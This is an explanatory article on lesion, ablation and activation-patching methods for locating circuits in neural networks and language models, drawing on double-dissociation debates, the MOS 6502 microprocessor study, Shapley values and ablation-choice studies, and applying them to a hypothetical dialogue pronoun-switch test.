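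A language model with billions of weights can still have this problem. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating a single head made performance on one task collapse. A researcher can look for such heads directly, because the components of a transformer add their outputs together. For the pronoun switch, the researcher divides each head's contribution to the gap between "your" and "my" by the whole gap. If some ratios are near or above 1, a dissociation on a handful of items is weak evidence.

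### Are the two results in conflict?

Bullinaria thinks that Plaut's result agrees with his own. He and Chater were describing damage to a fully distributed network, in which every location does the same job. Plaut damaged two locations that contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, so it is not surprising that the damage caused opposite deficits. Bullinaria thinks they disagree only about whether to call the locations modules.

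Writers use the word "module" in very different ways. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to most information from elsewhere in the mind, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of those properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word altogether. Researchers who study language models could do so fairly easily by reporting which heads they removed and how the scores changed.

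This explains why damage to two locations produced opposite deficits, but not how damage to one location could produce either deficit. The small size of Plaut's network is a plausible explanation. It had only 10 units in each hidden layer, and Bullinaria still found large single contributions with 30.

A double dissociation can also be genuine in a system that has no separate parts. The visual cortex is laid out like a map of the visual field. Damage to one place can leave a person blind in the upper left, and damage to another can leave a person blind in the lower right, but there is no natural boundary between the two places. A language model might similarly handle kinds of text along a continuum, with chat at one end, novels at the other, and interviews and screenplays in between. Testing only chat and quoted speech would make the continuum look like two parts. If the damage from each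 lesion fell off gradually across several intermediate formats, that would suggest a continuum.

Chater later concluded that double dissociation is not a reliable abstract principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) were more hopeful. They recognized that newer networks, whose modules are less rigid, might make evidence from damage less informative, but they did not expect this, and they discussed two models of spelling with blurred boundaries between modules. The two positions are close, since Chater objects only to a general rule for inferring separate parts from a pattern of scores.

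### Frequent exceptions and rare rules

Bullinaria allows one exception to the finding that large distributed networks give only single dissociations. A study that seemed to contradict him led to its discovery.

In 1993 Virginia Marchman trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. After damage it lost regular verbs and kept irregular ones, the reverse of what Bullinaria and Chater would expect. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones, since irregular verbs such as "went" are common in English. Bullinaria argues that the effect she attributed to regularity was due to frequency. When he made the irregular items 20 times as frequent, his own network learned them before the rare regular ones. As he increased the damage, the performance curves for the two types of item crossed, which is a resource artefact.

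Bullinaria then varied the frequency ratio over five orders of magnitude. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones, moderate damage mostly destroyed regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections both had this effect, but at different rates. By carefully choosing the amount of each kind of lesion, he could produce a true crossover between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, even though the network had no separate parts for them.

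This doesn't contradict the proof that a single shared resource cannot produce a crossover, because removing units and removing connections differ in kind, not just in amount. It does suggest that the candidate and control lesions should be of the same kind. If a researcher removed whole heads from one circuit and scattered connections from the other, the difference in method could produce a crossover.

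Bullinaria admits that his example needs two factors in careful balance, and asks whether this could happen outside a simulation. It can in language, because over generations speakers tend to drop irregular words or make them regular unless they use them often. The irregular words that survive are therefore mostly frequent, and a comparison of regular and irregular words is likely to be a comparison of rare and frequent words as well.

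### Chat and screenplay as training data

Chat and screenplay differ in both respects. A chat model's late training includes a great many conversations, whereas screenplays are probably a small part of its training data. Chats are also more regular. Two parties normally take turns, and "my" in one turn usually becomes "your" in the next. In a screenplay, a third character may interrupt, or Ben may turn away from Ana and speak to himself. Matching the sentences, as the items about lost keys do, does not remove these differences.

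If networks keep what is frequent and regular, chat should survive most lesions better than a screenplay does. A candidate lesion that ruins chat and spares the screenplay is therefore good evidence, because it goes against the general tendency. A control lesion that ruins the screenplay and spares chat is weaker evidence, because almost any lesion might have that effect. The tendency is harder to guess for quoted speech, since novels are full of it.

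Random lesions will show which format is more fragile. Suppose that ablating random sets of 20 heads causes average damage of 0.10 to chat and 0.30 to the screenplay. The control lesion would then have to damage the screenplay by much more than 0.30 to be evidence that it specifically affects the screenplay.

Whether a lesion appears to cause a dissociation also depends on the score. In the invented example above, S is 10 for the regular item and 4 for the irregular one. A lesion that halves both leaves 5 and 2. Only the regular item is still above the threshold of 2.2, so a researcher who counts right answers will see a dissociation. A damage score based on the gap between two logits would be 0.50 for both items and show no dissociation. This is another reason to prefer logit gaps to accuracy, although real lesions in a transformer do not shrink everything evenly.

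Frequency and regularity are two of many such factors. Bullinaria also lists the number of similar items, the sparseness of a representation and the correlations between its features, and says that their effects are easy to confuse. A researcher is unlikely to match chats and screenplays on all of them.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neural networks are hard to understand even when they are small. A microprocessor is better understood, because engineers designed it and can say what each part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied several standard neuroscience methods, including lesions, to a microprocessor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

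Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502. This chip and a nearly identical one powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They lesioned one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Although they describe this as removing transistors, they actually forced each one to stay on.

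| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

For about 5 per cent of the transistors, a lesion stopped exactly one game. If lesioning one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and lesioning another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation. It is far cleaner than any pair of patients could provide, because the chip behaves the same way every time, each lesion affects a single transistor, and a game either starts or doesn't. Jonas and Kording suggest, not quite seriously, that there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor", then call the finding "grossly misleading".

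The transistors belong to small circuits that do simple jobs. Any program may use the full adder, for example, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. The Stanford commentary *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that the design reserves no transistors for particular programs.

Damage to a part that several games use could stop only one of them, though Jonas and Kording do not trace individual cases. For example, Donkey Kong might use a certain instruction before its first picture, while Pitfall might not use it until a few seconds later. Because the experiment covered only the start of each game, a fault in the part that carries out that instruction would then stop only Donkey Kong. Forcing a transistor on would also do no harm to a game that needed it on anyway.

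The lesions correctly showed that the game needs the transistor, since it fails without it. But even if no other game needs that transistor, it doesn't follow that the transistor is there for this game. Jonas and Kording seem to have become more careful about this. In their preprint, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that such transistors might be "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version, which has the same title, they described them as "uniquely necessary".

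Even "uniquely" depends on which games are compared. With three games, it means that the other two started without the transistor, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would hold for more games. A test on dialogue has the same weakness. A candidate circuit that passes with all five formats might still do a general job that happens to be needed in the chat and the transcript but not in the three control texts. One could check by adding formats, such as an exchange of letters in which Ana writes that she has lost her keys and Ben's reply begins, "Dear Ana, I will help look for". If the candidate lesion also ruins Ben's letter, the circuit probably handles replies of any kind.

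Jonas and Kording say that their lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip was running. If it had repeated the same piece of arithmetic at every step, for example, they could have looked for the parts needed for that arithmetic. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Researchers who study language models are in a better position than neuroscientists, since they write the input and can change one word at a time. It would help them to say in advance what operation the candidate circuit performs, such as swapping "my" and "your" when the speaker changes, because "handles dialogue" is too broad a description to identify an operation, as is "runs Donkey Kong" for part of a chip.

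Lesion studies can still identify real parts if the lesions are on the right scale. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes a fictional neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She picks out the few that have trouble only with video output and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, though the story later raises the question of whether she understands how the computer works. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they would not call the result understanding.

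A video card does one job that shows up directly in behaviour, whereas a transistor contributes to many jobs, none of which is running a game. Attention heads are probably somewhere in between. A set of 20 heads that the model needs for chat could be like a video card, or it could be 20 unrelated parts that the model uses more for chat than for the control texts. One way to tell is to study how the heads affect one another.

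### Removing parts in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, replied to Jonas and Kording by blaming the practice of lesioning one element at a time. They extended this criticism to double dissociations, because each half still comes from a single lesion.

The test case was a small network that plays Space Invaders. A program evolved its layout, which had only 19 neurons, 12 of which received information about the screen. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,652 for a human player, so it had learned something but was not a strong player.

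Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection one at a time and got conflicting results. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most harm of any lesion. But removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, did no harm.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. One of the inputs excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. Cutting that input as well removes the excitation, and the player recovers. Neurologists use the term "Sprague effect" for similar cases, in which a second lesion partly or completely restores what the first took away.

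To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it gives a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Suppose the parts of a network are added back one by one in some order. Each part's contribution is the change in score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

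value of part i = average of [score with i and the parts before it − score with only the parts before it]

A reduced version with invented scores shows how this works for the loop and the input.

| Connections left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Loop and input | 300 |
| Input only | 100 |
| Loop only | 300 |
| Neither | 300 |

Removing the loop from the intact network lowers the score by 200 points and removing the input doesn't change it, so single lesions would make the input look irrelevant. The two can be added back in either order. Adding the loop first and then the input changes nothing at either step. Adding the input first lowers the score by 200, and adding the loop then raises it by 200. The loop's Shapley value is therefore (0 + 200) / 2 = 100, and the input's is (0 − 200) / 2 = −100. The negative value shows that the input causes the drop in score, which no single lesion could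 show.

The real network gave the same pattern. Fakhar and Hilgetag could not try every order, so they sampled 1,000. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important neuron and its loop as the most important connection, while the input that excites neuron 0 had a large negative value. When they analyzed pairs of connections, the effects of the loop and this input depended on each other more than those of any other pair.

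Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes had no such relation to the Shapley values. Agreement between the two single-lesion measures therefore doesn't confirm the ranking from single lesions, because both measures can be misleading.

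In the dialogue test, removing the candidate circuit might ruin chat only because the circuit was suppressing another part of the model that interferes with chat, not because the circuit's heads produce dialogue themselves. A researcher who suspects this can remove other heads along with the circuit and see whether chat recovers.

Shapley values would make the search more systematic. A circuit of 20 heads has 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million, but sampling 1,000 orders in which to lesion the heads would take at most about 20,000 lesions per format. That is feasible for a small model and a short task. The researcher could then compare each head's Shapley value for chat and for quoted speech. For all 512 heads of a small model, 1,000 orders would take about half a million lesions. This is an obstacle because whatever the circuit suppresses may well be outside it. Shapley values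 have still been useful on a fairly large scale, for example in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025), which divides the brain into 150 areas.

If 20 heads each have a small value for chat, the researcher should add up the values before concluding that chat doesn't need them. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) compares the parts of a network to players in an orchestra. Each violinist has a small value, because the other string players usually cover for one who leaves, but the values of the whole string section may add up to a great deal.

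But Shapley values do not resolve Jonas and Kording's main objection. Fakhar and Hilgetag used only one game, so they could not test whether any part was specific to it. They also acknowledge that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. A transistor could have a high value for Donkey Kong and zero for Space Invaders and still be part of an adder.

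## How the choice of ablation changes the result

In 2026 an amateur researcher reported on an online forum that a promising result had not held up under a different ablation method. The researcher was studying Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into thousands of simpler signals called features. One feature became active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time in a short stretch of text. Setting the output of one attention head to zero cut the feature's activity by 57 per cent, so the head seemed to drive the feature. But replacing the same output with its average raised the activity by 7 per cent.

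The experiment covers one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The two methods also gave similar results in another case, where ablating a different head reduced a different feature by about 30 per cent. But the researcher had already half drafted a report describing the first result as a circuit with one head and one feature, and someone testing a dialogue circuit could make the same mistake.

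### What each replacement removes

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output on an input x into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on input x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the difference from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so it removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another input, x′, which removes δ(x) and adds δ(x′).

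To see how this affects a score, suppose a head in the pronoun switch adds 3 to the logit difference between "your" and "my" when "your" is correct, and subtracts 1 when "my" is correct.

| Replacement for the head's output | Added to the gap when "your" is right | Added when "my" is right |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over a balanced set | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over "your" items only | 3 | 3 |
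| Output on a random item | 3 or −1 | 3 or −1 |

The score reverses the subtraction for "my" items, so the intact head contributes (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 on average. Every replacement in the table contributes 0 on average over a balanced set. If heads only added to the logits, the choice of replacement would not change the average score.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters when the test set is unbalanced. If every item calls for "your" and the mean comes from the same items, mean ablation leaves the full 3 in place, and the head looks useless. Something similar may have happened in the forum experiment, where the average came from the test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head responds to every repetition in much the same way, some of that response would remain in the average. The researcher instead attributed the difference to zero ablation, because no head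 had output exactly zero during training. Both explanations are plausible, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Damage from abnormal activations

Even on a balanced set, the result in real models depends on the replacement, because later heads and MLP layers also use the head's output. Training fits those layers to the values that earlier layers produce. If a head's output always includes a large constant, later layers may come to depend on the constant even though it carries no information about the input. Removing it puts the model off-distribution, meaning that its internal activations are unlike any it produces on ordinary text. Performance can then fall for reasons unrelated to the head's function.

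*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input, and this is the effect a researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat one input as another, or can conflict with what the other components carry and make later activations incoherent.

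Resample ablation can spoof even when the activation it inserts is a normal one. In the item where Ana has lost her own keys, a researcher might insert a head's output from an item where she has found Ben's. That head now indicates that the keys are Ben's, while the rest of the model still indicates that they are Ana's. Inserting a mean avoids some of this conflict, but the head may never produce that value. For example, the head in the table adds either 3 or −1, so it never produces its mean of 1.

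### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the replacement that does the least harm. They call it optimal ablation, and it uses a single constant, a*, for all inputs:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with output fixed at a, intact model)

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. In their main comparison, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They start a at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

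Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any of them, so it deletes as much as zero, mean or resample ablation does. It also never does more harm than they do, when harm is measured the same way on the same inputs. Zero and the mean are constants, so a*, the best constant, does no more harm than either. Resampling draws its replacement at random without regard to the input, so its expected harm is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the harm from the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any extra harm from the other methods must be due to spoofing.

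One study measured how much harm the replacement value itself adds in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By the study's reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component on this task comes from using zero as the replacement value. Zeroing can be especially harmful if the ablated set includes a neuron with extreme values, and part of the gap between methods may just reflect how much each one changes the activations.

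The methods also ranked components differently. As a reference, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a nearly identical prompt that lacks the relevant information, here one with random names. For the pronoun switch, such a prompt might be "I have lost the keys", which keeps everything except the owner. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who picks the top 20 heads by zero ablation may therefore get a rather different circuit than one who uses counterfactual ablation.

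Optimal ablation has some drawbacks for a dialogue test. If every item calls for "your", the best constant will favour "your", so the items used to fit it must be balanced. A constant fitted to chats will also differ from one fitted to screenplays, so the two formats would no longer receive the same lesion. Fitting a single constant to a mixture of formats solves that problem but allows more spoofing in each. Fitting also takes time, because the best constants for a set of heads depend on which heads are in it. A comparison with 999 random pairs of lesions would need a new fit for every pair.

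### The same circuit with different scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) looks at the reverse experiment, in which the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. If the circuit is a good explanation of the behaviour, performance should survive. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it does, and the paper tests how much this score depends on the ablation method.

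Miller and colleagues took a published circuit for the task with the two names and changed one ablation choice at a time. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the intact model's logit gap. They had used mean ablation on whole components and had left each circuit component intact only at the token positions where they believed it contributed to the task. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating the remaining components at every position also lowered the scores, while ablating connections instead of whole components raised them. Across the combinations of choices, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent.

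Scores were also higher when the mean was computed over more prompts. Averaging the logit gaps before taking a percentage gave lower scores than taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. The damage score for dialogue involves the same choice. Suppose a lesion changes the gap from 4.0 to 3.6 on one item and from 0.1 to −0.3 on another. The damage is 0.10 on the first and 4.00 on the second, which averages to 2.05. If the researcher averages the gaps first, the damage is (2.05 − 1.65) / 2.05, or about 0.20. Averaging the gaps first is more sensible because an item that the intact model barely gets right cannot dominate the score.

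The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct, as a tiny transformer with a known program shows. The program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every input. Resampling therefore leaves that connection's signal unchanged, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing removes the signal, and the program fails. An earlier study compared the results of three automatic search methods based on resampling with the circuit that is correct for zeroing, and so found the methods partly wrong on such programs. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the correct circuit for resampling, all three had recovered it perfectly.

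Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being tested. In the example with two names, zeroing tests both how the model determines that the next word should be a name and how it chooses between the names. Mean ablation tests only how it chooses, because a name comes next in every prompt and the mean activations preserve that information.

### The case for keeping zero ablation

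Studies from 2025 still used several methods. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes zero ablation and a version that replaces a head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head. The inserted vector is a real output, but later layers would normally receive it from the other head. Nam and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, which could turn a head down partly. Over 10 fits from different random starting points, 84.0 per cent of heads counted as helpful or harmful in at least one fit, but far fewer did so in every fit. How much a head matters therefore also depends on which other heads the same fit turned down.

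Park and colleagues knew of Li and Janson's work but still used zero ablation to study heads that become active when further training improves a model's mathematical reasoning. Mean ablation needs a reference corpus, the set of texts used to compute the average, and theirs was hard to build because mathematical problems and their solutions vary so much in length and content. They tried mean ablation in a pilot on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating five "reasoning heads" lowered its score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. Ablating five heads from the circuit the model had before the further training had the same effect, so mean ablation hardly distinguished the two groups.

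This is a fair practical objection, since an average over very different texts may not represent any of them. But the two groups may have mattered equally for those problems, in which case mean ablation gave the right answer. Zero ablation separates the groups better, but that is no reason to prefer it if the separation comes from spoofing. Park and colleagues describe zeroing as an aggressive test of turning a group of heads off completely, and they treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

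Results from zero ablation call for some caution. In one study, the smaller of two versions of a model scored 0.00 on all four mathematics and science benchmarks after a group of heads from its circuit for trivia questions was zeroed. The same procedure in the version with 7 billion parameters lowered two scores by at most 2.4 points and raised the other two. The trivia heads in the smaller model may do something that all text requires, or the zeros may have pushed its activations so far from their usual distribution that it could no longer produce sensible text. A mean or optimal ablation of the same heads would help to distinguish these explanations.

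### Preserving the attention patterns

Ablating one head can also change where later heads attend. *Pattern-preserving ablation* prevents this, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) sets it out in two steps:

1. Run the intact model and save every head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier position.
2. Run the model again on the same input with the chosen head's output at zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

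Later heads then attend to the same positions as in the intact model, so the lesion can change only what they copy from those positions. In full ablation, the lesion can also change which positions they attend to.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the two versions gave similar results. They ablated one head at a time in models of at most 410 million parameters to see how each head affected the match between the models' predictions and human reading times. Larger lesions could well give different results, because they can disturb more later patterns.

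Suppose that, in the dialogue test, the candidate lesion causes damage of 0.90 to chat under full ablation and 0.20 when the patterns are preserved. The circuit would then mainly direct later heads to the right word, perhaps Ana's "my", and those heads would do the copying. The low figure would not mean that the circuit is unimportant, because the saved patterns come from a run in which the circuit was intact and still reflect some of its work.

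### Chat means and screenplay means

Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the texts used to compute the mean. A mean over chats keeps the effects of the chat template and the fact that an assistant is replying, and removes only what differs between chats, such as who owns the keys. Using a mean over screenplays to ablate a chat also removes the signs that the text is a chat, and may add signs that it is a screenplay.

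A hypothetical head that outputs a single number shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. In chats it outputs 4 or 6, depending on whose keys are missing, and in screenplays it outputs 0 or 2. The two outputs differ by 2 in both formats, so the head distinguishes the owners equally well in each.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Average shift in chat | Average shift in screenplay |
|---|---|---|---|
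| Zero | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean over chats | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean over screenplays | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean over an equal mixture | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Each format's own mean | 5 in chat, 1 in screenplay | 1 | 1 |

If large shifts in a head's output do general harm, zeroing this head or replacing its output with the screenplay mean will damage chat and spare the screenplay. The lesion looks specific to chat only because the inserted value is abnormal in chats. Using the chat mean instead will damage the screenplay and spare chat. A researcher could therefore produce a complete double dissociation from two heads that both behave exactly this way, by using the screenplay mean for the candidate lesion and the chat mean for the control lesion.

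Replacing activations with each format's own mean avoids the problem, but it can miss a circuit that is specific to dialogue. Suppose the circuit signals that the model is one party to a conversation, and later heads depend on that signal to choose the right pronoun. The signal is the same in every chat, so the chat mean preserves it and the ablation doesn't impair pronoun choice.

A much less interesting head can give the same results. It might attend to the template's special markers in every chat and add a constant that is useless in itself but that later layers have adapted to. Zeroing either head would harm performance only on chat, and replacing its output with its mean over chats would not harm performance at all.

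Replacing a head's output in chats with its mean output over plain transcripts should help to show whether the head responds to conversation or to the chat markers. If it responds to conversation, the mean should contain that signal, so the replacement should do little damage. If it responds to the markers, the mean would lack the constant signal they produce, and performance on chats should suffer.

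### Repeating the test with every replacement

A researcher can check for these problems by repeating all 10 cells of the test (two lesions in five formats) with each replacement and each reference corpus. There are six natural choices of corpus, one for each format and one that mixes them equally. Mean, resample and optimal ablation each use all six, and zero ablation needs none, which makes 19 versions of the test and 190 damage scores. At 200 items per cell, that is 38,000 runs on short texts. This is manageable for a small model, although fitting the optimal constants and repeating the random lesions would add substantial computation. Within each version, both lesions must use the same replacement and corpus.

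For mean ablation, the researcher should average activations at the same word in the shared sentences instead of at the same token number, because the word "my" comes at a different distance from the start in each format. The researcher can match second-person prose only roughly, for example at the last word before the answer.

| Where the crossover appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In every version, and with each format's own mean | The circuits carry information that varies between items, and each format needs only one of them |
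| With zero, but not with any mean or optimal constant | The zeros pushed the model off-distribution |
| With zero and other formats' means, but not with each format's own | The circuits carry something constant within a format, which may or may not be useful |
| With only one reference corpus | That corpus supplies values that are abnormal in one of the formats |

A researcher who looks at all 19 versions before choosing one will probably find one that supports the hypothesis. It is better to name the main version in advance and report the rest alongside it. If the claim is that the circuit swaps "my" and "your", each format's own mean is a sensible choice, because the right pronoun varies between items. If the claim is that the circuit registers that a conversation is taking place, a mean over the equal mixture of formats would be a better test, because each format's own mean would leave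 that information in place.

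## Heads that pass an ablation test and fail a patching test

A candidate circuit might have nothing to do with who owns the keys and still pass every version of the ablation test, because it helps the model process the prompt in some general way. We can check this by patching a head's output from one chat into another and seeing whether the owner in the model's answer changes.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran ablation and patching tests on the same attention heads. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came in six families of 25, covering arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, clock times and, as a control, factual recall.

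### Four tests of the same heads

Quirke first zeroed one head at a time and measured the drop in the log probability of the right answer. A head's selectivity was the drop on one family minus the largest drop on any other. Quirke then grouped the five most selective heads for each model and family into a set, giving 18 sets. Thirteen were cleanly selective, two also did wider damage, and three failed.

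Some of these sets form double dissociations, although Quirke does not present them that way. Removing Llama's digit heads lowered the log probability by 0.545 on digit questions and by at most 0.014 on any other family. Removing its comparison heads lowered the log probability by 0.611 on comparisons and by at most 0.098 on any other family. With only these ablation results, a researcher would have fairly good grounds for reporting two specialised circuits.

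The next test was decodability, meaning whether a simple classifier can read the task from the heads' outputs. Given the outputs of each set of five heads, the classifier identified the right family for 76 to 93 per cent of prompts, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

After zeroing a head at every position, Quirke restored its normal output at either the prompt positions or the answer positions. In eight of nine representative cases, restoring it at the prompt positions reversed at least 70 per cent of the damage. The exception was an arithmetic head in Qwen, for which restoring the output at the prompt positions reversed 2 per cent of the damage and restoring it at the answer positions reversed all of it. That head seems to support the answer after the model has worked it out.

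In the last test, transfer, Quirke stored a head's output on a prompt such as "Which number is the largest?" and inserted it into a matched prompt that asked for the smallest. If the head carried the choice of computation, this should have shifted the model's answer towards the largest number. None of the eight remaining cases passed this test.

| Model and family | Heads patched | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in log probability of the source prompt's answer |
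|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in a control |
| Llama, digits | 1 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 1 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 1 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 1 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 5 | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | 1 | 0.95 | +0.126, with similar movement in a control |
| Mistral, comparison | 5 | 0.83 | +0.088, with similar movement in a control |

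The Qwen head for clock times was apparently carrying a good deal of the source prompt's context, not addition in particular. Patching its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more than three times as probable. But in the control, where both prompts required the same computation, the patch made the source prompt's answer nearly four times as probable. Even impossible answers became more probable.

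This also explains how a head can pass the reversal test without carrying the computation. The restored output comes from the same prompt, so it repairs the damage whether the model needed the computation, the numbers or the format from it. Transferring output from a different prompt distinguishes these cases if the controls hold the right things constant. Quirke used one control with the same computation, another with the same answer, and a third that inserted a prompt's own activations back into it, which should change nothing.

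The heads that had no effect on transfer are harder to interpret. They may be needed to process the prompt correctly without determining which computation the model uses, or each may contribute a small part to a selection that is spread over many heads. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, so the failures don't show that no head could pass.

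### Restoring a clean activation or inserting a corrupted one

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs the original. The two tests can give opposite results for the same head.

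For the pronoun switch, the clean chat could contain "I have lost my keys" and the corrupted one "I have lost the keys", as in counterfactual ablation. Suppose two heads carry the owner's identity, and the gap between "your" and "my" is 4 in the clean chat and 0 in the corrupted one. The effect of patching only one head depends on how the model combines the two.

| How the two heads combine | Gap after restoring one clean output | Gap after inserting one corrupted output |
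|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 |
| Their contributions add up | 2 | 2 |

In the top row, the heads are redundant. Noising either one leaves the gap at 4, so both look irrelevant, whereas denoising finds both. Backup heads behave roughly like this. If the model needs both heads, noising finds them and denoising misses them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising cannot recover all the parts of an either-or arrangement, and denoising cannot recover all the parts of an arrangement that requires both. Both directions work when the heads' contributions are additive. A researcher who doesn't know how the candidate circuit combines its heads should therefore run both and patch heads in groups.

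Another weakness of denoising is that a late head's output in the clean run already reflects what all the earlier heads computed. Restoring that output alone can bring back "your", even if the head only passes on their results. Heimersheim and Nanda would call the restored head a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the necessary information passes, rather than the whole circuit.

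The difference between an open prompt and one that already has an answer may also help explain Quirke's failures. In one check, Quirke injected into Qwen a vector known to carry a task. This raised success from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Similarly, a patch into a subtraction prompt has to overcome everything else in the model that indicates subtraction, and one head may be too weak to do so even if it carries the operation.

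Quirke also trained three tiny models to add and subtract. In one of them, the patch could override the instruction, with success rising from 4 to 94 per cent. The method can therefore detect an override in principle, but this patch was applied to the residual stream of a toy model rather than to a single head in a large one. For the dialogue test, it makes sense to patch into "I have lost the keys", which names no owner, before trying to reverse the owner in a chat that names one.

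### A chat with the speakers exchanged

Swapping the two labels is not enough to reverse the owner. If Ben loses his keys and Ana offers to look for them, the right word is still "your", because the word depends on whether the owner is the current speaker, and swapping both labels doesn't change that.

A slightly longer chat solves the problem. Ana, the user, says "I have lost my keys", and Ben, the assistant, replies "I have lost nothing today". Ana then asks "What happens next?" and Ben begins "I will look for", so the next word should be "your". In the exchanged version, Ana and Ben swap their first lines, so the next word should be "my". The two chats contain the same sentences, and the turns still alternate as the chat template requires.

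The exchange also changes which sentence comes first, so a head that tracks only sentence order could pass. A second pair of chats can rule this out by keeping the order and changing one word, from "I have lost my keys" to "I have lost your keys". With that pair alone, a head might pass by responding only to the changed word. A head that reverses the answer in both pairs is more likely to carry the owner's identity.

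The size of the effect can be measured as the share of the distance that the patch moves the gap:

transfer = (gap before − gap after) / (gap before − gap in the source chat)

If the gap is 4 in the original chat, −4 in the exchanged chat and −2 in the patched run, transfer is (4 + 2) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A patch that only breaks the model could bring the gap to 0 and score 0.50 without carrying any information about the owner. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this weakness of logit differences and recommend checking each answer separately. A real transfer should make "my" more probable, whereas general damage should mostly make "your" less probable.

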